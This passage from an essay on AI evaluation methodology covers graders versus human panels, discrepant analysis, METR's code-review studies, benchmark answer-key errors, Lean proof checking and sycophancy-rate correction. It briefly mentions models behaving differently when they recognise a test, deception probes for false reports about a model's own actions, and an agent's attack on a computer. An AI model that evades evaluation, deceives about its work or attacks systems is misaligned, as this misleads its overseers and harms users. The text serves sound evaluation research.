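3. Check whether the residual correlates with something that shouldn't affect the code, such as the speaker's accent.

In practice it is better to do this in one step, by fitting

$$y = a + bx + cz + e$$

where $y$ is the human code, $x$ the instrument reading, $z$ the suspected influence and $e$ whatever remains. The question is then whether $c$ differs from zero. Doing it in separate steps can understate the influence when $x$ and $z$ are related, because the first step credits some of the effect of $z$ to $x$. For yes-or-no codes, researchers usually use logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a "yes" in a similar way.

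A correlation between the residual and accent is evidence of bias, but it has another possible explanation. If speakers with strong accents also changed the vowel in a way that the acoustic measurements missed, coders who heard it accurately would produce the same correlation. The accent scores might not help to rule this out. Sloos (2012), in *Standard or Dialect?*, explored having native speakers judge how strong someone's accent is, and such judges could be responding to the same unmeasured property. (The word-length effect in the coding of "-in" and "-ing" raised a similar problem.)

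Changing what raters believe while keeping the recording the same can show whether their beliefs affect their judgments. In *Same stimuli, same subjects, different perception*, listeners with phonetic training heard identical Chinese syllables in two sessions. The researchers told them in one session that the speech was a Mandarin dialect and in the other that it was a Wu dialect. Wu has breathy stop consonants and Mandarin doesn't, and the listeners reported breathy stops more often when they believed they were hearing Wu. Because the sound was the same in both sessions, an unmeasured property of it can't explain the difference.

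That experiment makes Sloos's interpretation more plausible, though it doesn't show that the coders of *Bären* were biased. To test this directly, the coders could transcribe the vowels again, cut out of the surrounding speech so that the accent was harder to recognise. Isolated vowels are also harder to judge, so the coders would probably make more errors of every kind. A weaker correlation between those errors and accent would be the evidence for bias.

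### Patterns in a grader's disagreements

An evaluator can use the same method on a grader and a panel by predicting the panel's verdict from the grader's score, then adding candidates such as the length of the reply or the name of the model that wrote it. Suppose that the grader scores replies from 1 to 5 and the panel flags these shares of them (invented figures):

| Grader's score | Short replies flagged by the panel | Long replies flagged by the panel |
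|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 15% | 28% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |

Among replies with the same score, the panel's odds of flagging a long reply are a little over twice its odds of flagging a short one. The raters may be growing impatient with long replies and judging them harshly, or the grader may be scoring long replies too low, and the figures fit either explanation.

To separate them, the evaluator could shorten some of the long replies by cutting only neutral material. The grader would then score both versions, and separate groups of blinded raters would judge one version each. Length was affecting the raters if they flag fewer of the shortened replies, and it was affecting the grader if the grader's scores rise. This test is imperfect because cutting neutral sentences makes flattery a larger share of what remains, and some people would reasonably call the shortened reply more sycophantic.

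The model's name is a natural candidate for the cause if the raters could see it, but a residual can correlate with the name even when nobody is biased. In the earlier example, two models are sycophantic in 9% and 20% of their replies, and the invented grader makes errors at the same rates on both. A panel that never makes a mistake and never sees a name will confirm 57% of the grader's flags for the first model and 77% for the second, because a flag is more likely to be right when the behaviour is more common.

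The *Bären* study could have the same problem. If the acoustic measurements contained some error and strongly accented speakers really pronounced the vowel differently, even unbiased coders' judgments would leave a residual that correlated with accent. In the AI case, the evaluator can test for this by hiding the models' names from a new group of raters. If the difference between the models remains, the names didn't cause it.

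Testing many candidates also makes a false positive likely. Choosing a few in advance helps, as does finding a pattern in half of the replies and checking it in the other half.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests and maintainers' judgments, for example, cover different properties. A test suite checks whether code produces the right results, while a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether others will be able to read, document and extend the code.

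For METR's *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation group had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the tests written by the original human developers 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, and none was ready to use, including the four that had passed the tests. They recorded these problems:

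| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first problem, which the tests were designed to catch, was much less common in submissions that passed. Passing gave little information about the other problems, as one would expect if the tests and the reviewers were measuring partly different things. But the last column has only four submissions, so a single submission changes a figure by 25 points. The staff also knew that an AI had written the code.

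METR then ran a larger study with better blinding, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for a popular benchmark. Nobody told the maintainers who had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed. On average, the share of patches they would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

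That figure already includes a correction for noise. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Those two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted 23%, or 33% after the correction.

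The 68% is uncertain because it comes from so few patches. It could plausibly be between roughly 55% and 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dividing by 0.68 is also correct only if inconsistent maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the true gap is larger.

Measuring different properties doesn't explain the whole gap either. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, which the tests don't measure. But they rejected others because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and tests should catch those failures. An evaluator could close that part of the gap by writing better tests, but would need a separate measure for code quality.

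METR also checked whether the maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw the same problem several times, once for each model. After allowing for differences between models and problems, METR estimated that each later round changed the acceptance rate by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 3.7, so there was no sign of an effect.

Estimates of what models can do depend heavily on the choice of measure. METR estimated the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although both estimates required some extrapolation. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, since the models had only one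 attempt and no feedback.

### Why re-checking only the disagreements misleads

If an expert re-checks only the items on which the grader and the panel disagree, the expert will miss the mistakes they share and overestimate the grader's accuracy. Suppose the grader is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and the panel makes the same mistake on 50 of them. The expert finds only the grader's other 50 mistakes and reports that it is 95% accurate, when its true accuracy is 90%. The overestimate grows with the number of shared mistakes.

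Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They had used it to evaluate diagnostic tests since at least 1984, but according to Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, the first published concerns came only in 1996. Their example is a study of a new test for chlamydia, with the older method of growing the bacteria in a culture as the reference:

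| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 20 | 7 |
| New test negative | 3 | 294 |

The new test detected 20 of the 23 infections found by culture, a sensitivity of 87%. A third test, for the bacterium's DNA, found infection in 4 of the 7 specimens that were positive only on the new test, and in 2 of the 3 that were positive only on culture. Re-checking the disputed specimens raised the measured sensitivity to 24 of 26, or 92%.

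But the third test also found infection in 2 of the 294 specimens that were negative on both of the others. Adding those two lowers the sensitivity to 24 of 28, or 86%. Alonzo and Pepe estimate 83% because they also count as infected the specimen that was positive by culture but negative on the third test. Two more infections make a difference because the whole study had fewer than 30. If the third test had found nine, or 3% of the agreed negatives, their estimate would have dropped to 67%.

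The same thing can happen with sycophancy. Suppose an expert re-checks the 38 disputed replies in the invented example and upholds 18 of the grader's 29 lone flags and 6 of the panel's 9. The grader's sensitivity then appears to be 54 of 60, or 90%. But if 13 of the 426 replies that neither flagged were in fact sycophantic, again about 3%, the grader's true sensitivity is 54 of 73, or 74%.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that re-checking only the disagreements always raises sensitivity and specificity, because the expert can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The original figures may have been too low because of mistakes in the reference, so the new ones aren't necessarily further from the truth. But an evaluator who has re-checked only the disagreements can't tell which figures are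 closer.

Alonzo and Pepe's more basic objection is that the new test helps decide which specimens are retested, and so helps define the standard it must meet. They are especially concerned about a third test that makes the same kinds of error as the new one. An evaluator who uses a second language model to settle disputes between a grader and a panel runs this risk, because the second model may share the grader's errors and agree with it when it is wrong.

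The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements too, and scale up the errors found there:

$$\text{total errors} \approx \text{errors in disputed items} + \frac{\text{errors in sample}}{\text{sample size}} \times \text{number of agreed items}$$

In the example with 1,000 items, suppose the panel also made 40 mistakes that the grader didn't, which leaves 90 disputed items and 910 agreed ones. The expert checks all 90 disputed items and a random 200 of the agreed ones, or 290 items instead of 1,000. The random sample should contain about 11 of the 50 shared mistakes, which scales up to an estimate of 50. Adding the 50 mistakes that only the grader made gives an estimated total of 100, and so an estimated accuracy of 90% for the grader, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

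When the behaviour is rare, sampling the two kinds of agreement separately works better. In the sycophancy example, an expert could check all 36 replies that both the grader and the panel flagged, and spend most of the effort on the 426 that neither flagged. Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for the margin of error in such designs. In their invented example, 800 checks spread over the four cells of the table estimate sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks on specimens chosen without regard to the first two tests.

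METR did a small check of this kind. Its maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest. To test that assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. This is reassuring, but METR didn't choose the patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

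Another precaution is to investigate disagreements without changing the score, so that readers can see both the score and the reasons to doubt it. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, describes further testing of disputed specimens but still measures performance by the original comparison.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Discrepant analysis has returned in AI evaluation now that models sometimes know more than the people who write the answer keys. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists reviewed the 250 questions where the original grading had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, but not the 252 where it had accepted one. They attributed 143 of the rejections to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model.

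This strongly suggests that the model's original scores were too low, but the corrected scores are harder to interpret. Of the 202 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers removed 86 as faulty, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model went from about 96 correct answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the rise came from removing questions. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but nobody had looked for faults in the questions the model was marked as getting right.

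Another of the benchmarks covers condensed matter physics. The physicists checked all 50 of its questions and found faults in 30. Under the original grading, the model had at least one accepted answer to 36 of the 50, so at least 16 of the faulty questions were among those 36. An audit of only the rejected answers would have missed them. The accepted answers may still have been right, for example if the model guessed an assumption the question left out. The score on this benchmark also rose from 61% to 87% after the full audit, which supports the researchers' main conclusion.

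Deciding what caused each rejection also took judgment. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed about the cause in 56. In 34 of those cases, one blamed the question or answer key and the other blamed the grader, so both agreed that the model wasn't at fault. The reviewers had seen a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them agree more often than they would have on their own.

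Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each of those problems was right.

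The study's main text describes no similar check of answers that agreed with the key from the start. An automated analysis after the final runs did find two problems that hadn't fully specified their conventions, and the researchers changed the key to allow the conventions the models had used. On those two problems, a model and an expert could give different answers without either making a mistake, because they could be following different conventions.

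Re-checking only the disagreements probably did little harm here, because the researchers had designed the problems to have numerical answers that are hard to guess. Separate mistakes in a long calculation will rarely produce the same wrong number. The main danger is a mistake with a common source. An expert and a model could both rely on an error in the same published paper, and some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems. A sycophancy verdict has only two possible values, so a grader and a panel that both get a reply wrong will always agree, even when their mistakes are unrelated. Checking a sample of the agreements is therefore much more important for sycophancy verdicts.

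## Which reading should count as the reference

An evaluator can say that a grader or a panel made a mistake only by treating some other reading as correct. The choice of reference can reverse a conclusion without changing any verdicts. In the invented example, the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94% if the panel is the reference, while the panel has a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 98% if the grader is. Kappa is 0.61 either way because swapping the readings changes neither the observed agreement nor the agreement expected by chance. The panel's 55% sensitivity is also the grader's precision when the panel is the reference, so it isn't new information.

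These figures could occur if either the panel or the grader never made a mistake. Collecting more replies of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't rule out either possibility, so the choice of reference needs some other basis.

The reasons for treating one reading as the reference usually come from the nature of the property. Human judgment is the better candidate when the property consists in how people respond, and the instrument is better when the property is defined as whatever a certain procedure finds. For a hidden property, such as an intention to deceive, perhaps neither reading should be the reference. One could also hold that no reading is the reference in general, and that the choice depends on the decision the measurement is for.

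### When the property is in the listener

Kreiman, Gerratt and colleagues (1993), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Voice Quality*, describe voice quality as fundamentally perceptual. Patients seek treatment because they don't sound normal, and they often judge the treatment by whether they sound better. If a program scores a voice as less rough than before and every listener disagrees, the program has measured something other than roughness. Researchers therefore usually test acoustic measures against listeners' ratings. More recently, *The influence of listener experience, measurement scale and speech task* still calls listening the main reference standard for voice.

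The difficulty is that the ratings are so unreliable. In Kreiman and colleagues' own data, a single voice often received nearly the full range of possible ratings. They also reviewed 57 papers, and 17 of these didn't report whether raters gave the same rating twice. Many papers counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point of each other, which is a lenient standard. If two listeners choose at random on a scale with $n$ points, they will be that close with probability

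$$\frac{n + 2(n-1)}{n^2}$$

On a 5-point scale this is 52%, so a study that reports 70% agreement is only 18 points above chance.

One reply is that the rating task is at fault. According to Kreiman, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Validating a psychoacoustic model of voice quality*, ratings are unreliable mainly because listeners have trouble attending to one feature, such as roughness, within a complex sound. The researchers made a synthetic copy of each of 200 voices, half of them from people with diagnosed voice disorders, by setting values for pitch, loudness, noise and other acoustic properties. The listeners' task was easier than rating, since they only had to say whether two samples were identical. They could tell only two of the 200 copies from the originals well enough to meet the researchers' criterion, which corresponds to about 75% correct answers.

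This question has a right answer, because the researchers know which pairs were identical, whereas nobody knows the correct roughness of a voice. It also gives the instrument a role without making it the reference, since the acoustic settings describe the voice and listeners decide whether the description is good enough. But the first author had adjusted each copy by ear, and each sample was only one second of "ah".

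A good match also doesn't show how abnormal a voice sounds, which is what clinicians want to know. In a preliminary task, 100 people arranged voices along a line from most abnormal to normal. Their agreement with their own earlier judgments averaged 75.8%, but the average correlation between two listeners was only 0.27. Most of the disagreement between the clinicians who rated roughness from memory looked like noise. These listeners instead seem to have had stable but different ideas of a normal voice, which a better task can't change even if it reduces noise.

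Replacing the listeners with an instrument doesn't solve the problem either. Kreiman points out in *Reconciling quantification and meaning in voice quality* that acoustic measures haven't consistently explained even simple impressions, such as a speaker's age or emotion. A few common descriptions, including breathiness, do correspond to the main ways voices differ acoustically, but Kreiman considers that connection small compared with everything a voice conveys.

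This argument applies to AI models when the property is something like whether a reply is pleasant to read. It is harder to apply to sycophancy. A patient's own impression counts for a great deal in a voice clinic, but a flattered user may be delighted with the praise and is badly placed to judge whether it was excessive. The better reference is the judgment of people who know whether the user's claim was true and don't know which model replied. If these people split 60 to 40, and the split doesn't come from drifting standards or a form that forces them to choose one answer, then the split is itself the correct reading.

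### When a procedure defines the property

A voice onset time of 35 milliseconds stays 35 milliseconds even if every listener hears *d*. The listeners are right about what they heard, but they haven't measured the timing. An analyst who marks the release in the wrong place needs to measure more carefully rather than ask more listeners.

For computer-checked proofs, the software's result is the reference. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. If Lean rejects a step that experts accepted, the experts have to supply the missing argument or admit a mistake.

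In October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed problems in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typos and missing conditions, but the team also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

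The most substantial error concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a key component of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe reaching it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The flawed argument had stood for forty years in one of the most celebrated proofs in mathematics, and a survey of experts would only have made it look more secure.

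A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. For all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, it asserts that

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful, though nobody could prove it.

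The statement of the classification is much harder to check. It relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, and considered Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

A valid proof that every finite simple group is on the list is evidence that the definitions in the list don't describe the wrong groups. If one did, the right group would probably be missing, so the statement would be false and impossible to prove. But the proof can't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups, because every finite simple group would still be on the list.

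The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 was easier to certify in this respect. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's exact statement, and several checking programs confirmed that the proof was valid. Several programs are needed because any one of them may carry out the procedure incorrectly, as Lean itself has done because of a bug.

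People can also easily assume that a check covers more than it does. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed the Lean code verified the whole paper would have been wrong in those cases. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even if an AI writes the proofs.

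A valid Lean proof of the right statement does not establish that the original written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Lean can therefore serve as the reference for whether the theorem follows from the axioms, but somebody has to compare the written argument with the Lean one to find out whether the written proof is correct.

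In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly to treating mechanical checking as the standard for mathematics. They argue, as they did nearly fifty years ago with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it and building on it. The classification partly supports this view, because mathematicians' confidence in the theorem turned out to be justified. But the same process didn't find the faulty step in 1986 or in the decades that followed. Their case is stronger for understanding, which a mechanical check doesn't measure, so people are the reference when the question is whether people understand a proof.

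Few properties in AI evaluation have a strict definition. The share of factual questions on which a model switches to the user's wrong answer comes close. A panel can't overrule that count by judging the replies polite, but someone still has to decide whether to call it "sycophancy", and no procedure can settle that.

### When neither measure can observe the property

Whether a model intends to deceive does not depend on how readers respond to its text, and no agreed procedure defines such an intention. Human judges see only the text, and there are few confirmed examples of intended deception for training a probe. An evaluator who declares either the judges or the probe correct is assuming the answer they set out to find.

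Psychologists face the same situation with attributes such as anxiety. *Measurement in Science*, an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Eran Tal, describes their usual approach, construct validation. Psychologists state what the attribute should be related to, then check whether different measures of it fit those predictions.

An evaluator could test a deception probe by comparing its scores across conversations. In one, the model receives a wrong sales figure and repeats it. In another, it receives the right figure and a reason to hide it, and gives the same wrong figure. Only the second reply can be deceptive, so the probe should score it higher. But the probe might be reacting only to the conflict between the two figures, so the evaluator adds a third conversation in which the user already knows the right figure and has asked for a wrong one as a joke. The conflict remains but nobody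 is deceived, so the score should be lower than in the second conversation. A probe can fail these tests even if no reply has a certified label for "intention".

Even if the probe passes, the evidence is indirect. Tal's entry quotes a demanding definition by Denny Borsboom, which says a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the readings. Agreement between measures doesn't establish this, since a probe and a grader trained on the same labels may agree because of those labels.

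Construct validation also needs a serious theory of the attribute. Anna Alexandrova has criticised happiness researchers for often failing to develop one and relying instead on what respondents ordinarily mean by the word, which makes validation a narrow technical exercise. Evaluators of deception could make the same mistake if they never define what would count as an intention in a language model. Joel Michell makes the more basic criticism that psychologists assume their attributes come in amounts without seriously testing whether they do. A probe will return a number for every reply even if intentions to deceive don't come in degrees.

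For hidden properties, it seems right to treat neither the human judgment nor the instrument reading as the reference. In practice, this mostly changes how results are worded. "The probe detects deception with 95% accuracy" should become "the probe matches our labels 95% of the time", followed by an explanation of where the labels came from.

### Starting from the decision

The same recording can call for different references, depending on the question. For example, a child's *t* may have a slightly longer voice onset time than the child's *d*, though most people hear both as *d*. A therapist deciding whether to teach the distinction needs to know whether the child already makes it, so the acoustic measurement is the better guide. A parent who wants to know whether a new teacher will understand the child would learn more from listeners who don't know the child.

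Tal's entry describes a general version of this idea by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, who argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have a fuzzy scope that varies with context, so a single scale can't capture them without losing meaning. Researchers need several measures, and the choice depends on their goals and values. Sycophancy looks like such a concept. A company that gives medical information will worry most about a model that endorses false claims. A writing teacher may worry more about praise that discourages students from revising, even if every factual claim is true.

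People may choose whichever reference suits them. A developer that has promised to keep sycophancy below 10% would meet its target by the panel's rate of 9% but miss it by the grader's 13%. Wanting to meet the target is no reason to believe the panel, because nobody's goals affect whether a user's claim was false.

I find the idea more convincing if the decision selects the property, and the property then selects the reference.

 

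The medical company's decision depends on whether replies endorse false claims, so it should check the replies against established medical facts. The teacher's decision depends on how students respond to praise, so the students' behaviour matters more than scores from either the grader or a panel. An evaluator who writes down this reasoning before seeing any results can't later pick whichever reading is more convenient.

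How much harm each kind of mistake does is a separate question from which reading should count as the reference. A hospital worried about missing a dangerous reply can lower the threshold for sending replies to a doctor without assuming that every reply above the new threshold is dangerous.

### How thermometers came to correct the senses

In some sciences the reference has changed over time, and an instrument has ended up correcting the judgments that people first used to check it. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the coordination problem. To check whether a thermometer is accurate, someone has to compare it with the true temperature, which nobody can find without an accurate thermometer. Theory doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can apply a law about temperature to real objects before choosing a way to measure temperature.

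One solution is to stipulate which reading is the reference. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that "a measuring rod retains its length when transported" is a rule rather than a discovery, since no experiment could detect a force that distorted everything equally. AI evaluators do something similar when they declare the majority vote of a panel to be "ground truth". Tal's entry notes the drawback that a stipulated standard is arbitrary and fixed, whereas scientists choose standards partly on evidence and later replace them with better ones.

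In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how they manage this without a secure starting point, through a process he calls epistemic iteration. People first judged heat by touch. They then built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but have no numerical scale, and trusted them because they broadly matched what people felt. People could then use thermoscopes to correct their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but a thermoscope gives the same reading in both cases. Numerical thermometers refined the concept further. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them, because the scratched glasses still work well enough to show them.

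One of his examples shows how an error can shrink. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. The vessel should have started at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment. If $M$ is the temperature the mixture would have without the vessel, $x_n$ is the vessel's starting temperature and $k$ is the vessel's share of the total heat capacity, the next reading is

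$$x_{n+1} = (1-k)M + kx_n$$

With two litres of water at 20 degrees and one litre at 80, $M$ is 40. If the vessel starts at 50 and its share is 10%, the readings are 41, then 40.1, then 40.01. The first guess of 50 was 10 degrees too high, but only a tenth of the error remains after each round because the water contributes 90% of each reading.

Evaluators run loops like this too. They use human labels to build a grader, use the grader to find mistakes in the labels, and then improve both. In the physics audits, for example, models' answers exposed errors in the experts' answer keys. The laws of physics and mathematics played the role of the water, because the experts could rework a problem to see which answer was right. A sycophancy panel may have no comparable check. If raters revise their labels after seeing a grader's verdicts, and a developer then tunes the grader on the revised labels,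 the labels and the grader will agree more each time without necessarily becoming more accurate.

Thermometry also had instruments that worked on different principles. A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding as it gets hotter, so using one to test whether things expand with heat would seem circular. Scientists can avoid this by calibrating it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't presuppose thermal expansion. AI evaluation has fewer independent checks. Two language models used as graders may have been trained on much the same text, and a probe may have been trained on a grader's labels. A test suite with a reliable answer key is more independent, but it covers only part of what people mean by sycophancy.

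Thermometers can also be checked without a known temperature. The physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared them with one another, on the principle that instruments of the same type should agree when they measure the same thing. If they don't, at least one is wrong. Evaluators can apply the same test today, and the four 2026 models that graded the same conversations didn't agree very well. Instruments that do agree could still share a mistake.

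Scientists could also use laws to improve their measurements. Tal's entry describes Thomas Kuhn's example of Dalton's law, which holds that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming it was true. No law predicts how sycophantic a model should be, so evaluators can't use one to find out which of their instruments is inaccurate. What they measure is also less stable, because although stored replies don't change, developers replace models within months, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

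*Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that measurements made with the human senses, such as tests of smell, face the same problems as physical ones and can improve by the same kind of iteration. Voice onset time has a similar history. Researchers first judged it by whether it separated consonants that speakers of eleven languages already treated as different, and later used it to correct transcribers who wrote *d* for a child's *t*. Speakers' judgments still kept some authority. When voice onset time failed to separate Hindi's plain and breathy *b*, researchers continued to accept that the difference Hindi speakers heard was real.

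If evaluators keep refining their measures of sycophancy, they may find that the term covers more than one property. Excessive praise and giving in to false claims could have different causes and respond to different training. Splitting the concept in two would also be progress, because each new concept would be clearer than the original.

### Judging a measure by what happens later

The smell tests that Chang and Barwich discuss can also be useful to doctors even if nobody can say what a patient's true ability to smell is, because researchers have linked a declining sense of smell to neurodegenerative disease. The disease is an outside criterion, meaning an outcome that neither reading helped to produce.

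Tyler and colleagues found in 1993 that children with a covert contrast progressed faster in therapy than children without one. The transcripts used the same symbols for both groups, so they couldn't have predicted the difference. In a hypothetical group of 40 children who all seem to say "doe" for "toe", half have a covert contrast. After three months, 15 of the 20 with the contrast and 8 of the 20 without it produce a clear *t*. A therapist with only the transcripts would have expected the same progress from all 40, but the acoustic measurement would have identified the group that needed more help.

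Those children may have already been further along in learning to speak, so the result doesn't show that the covert contrast caused their progress. The contrast would still be useful for prediction, unless something easier to record, such as age, predicted progress equally well. Therapists usually judge progress by ear. If they did so here, the acoustic measurement was useful because it predicted what people would later hear, so human judgment is still the final standard under this criterion.

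Graders and probes could earn their value in the same way, though each possible outcome has its own problems:

| Instrument | Possible later outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy grader | Users still believe a false claim a week later | Some users would have kept the belief anyway |
| Grader for code | Maintainers have to repair or remove the code | Faults in rarely used code may never come to light |
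| Deception probe | Records show that the model didn't do what it reported | It covers only claims about the model's own actions |

User satisfaction would be a poor reference for measuring sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. A grader that predicted satisfaction well might be giving high scores to the replies it should flag.

The cases where the grader and the panel disagree are the most informative. Suppose 20% of users still hold a false belief a week after a reply that neither flagged, compared with 40% after a reply that only the grader flagged. The grader would then have detected something the panel missed. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size, an evaluator would need about 50 replies that only the grader flagged. The invented example had 29 such replies among 500, so the evaluator would have to follow up roughly 850 conversations.

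Even a clear difference might come from the users. Perhaps the grader tends to flag conversations with stubborn people, who would have kept their beliefs whatever the model replied. An experiment could rule this out by randomly giving some users the original reply and others a version without the flattery, then comparing their beliefs a week later.

Acting on an instrument's warnings also interferes with testing it. If a developer blocks every reply that a probe flags, the predicted harm never happens, and the warnings look like false alarms. The developer can avoid this by recording the probe's scores for a while without acting on them. That is acceptable for mild flattery but not for an agent that may be about to attack someone's computer. In dangerous cases, the developer has to observe the outcome in a simulation, like the one researchers used to replay Mythos 5's attack.

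A measure can also predict an outcome without measuring the property it is named after. A deception probe might predict false reports only because it reacts to long, difficult tasks, on which models make more false reports of every kind. The probe would still help a company decide which conversations to review first, but it wouldn't justify claiming that the model had intended to deceive.

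## Combining two imperfect readings into one estimate

In the invented example, the grader flagged 12% of 10,000 replies and the panel flagged 9% of the 500 it read. The panel's rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points (at 95% confidence) and leaves out the other 9,500 replies. The grader's margin is 0.6 points, but that covers only chance variation in the sample of replies, not the grader's mistakes. Several statistical methods for combining the two readings give rates between 7.6% and 8.7%, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about each reading's errors.

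### Correcting for the grader's errors

Epidemiologists often need to know how common a disease is when their screening test makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, it starts from the fact that a test flags some of the true cases and some of the others. If $\theta$ is the true rate, then

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

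and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the panel as the reference, the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93.6%, so the estimate is 0.056 / 0.736, or 7.6%, which is lower than the panel's 9%. The grader flagged 13% of the 500 replies but only 12% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher proportion of sycophantic replies than the full set.

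At a specificity of 88%, the same formula gives zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the grader's flags. Specificity matters so much for rare behaviours because nearly all replies lack the behaviour, and the grader could wrongly flag any of them. In this example, a one-point error in specificity changes the estimate by about 1.25 points, while a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by only 0.1.

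The panel passed 455 replies, which is enough to measure the specificity to within about 2.2 points. That uncertainty alone allows true rates from 4.7% to 10.4%. To measure the specificity to within half a point, the panel would have to judge about 9,200 acceptable replies, which is almost as much work as judging all 10,000.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for automated graders. They give its variance, the square of the standard error, as

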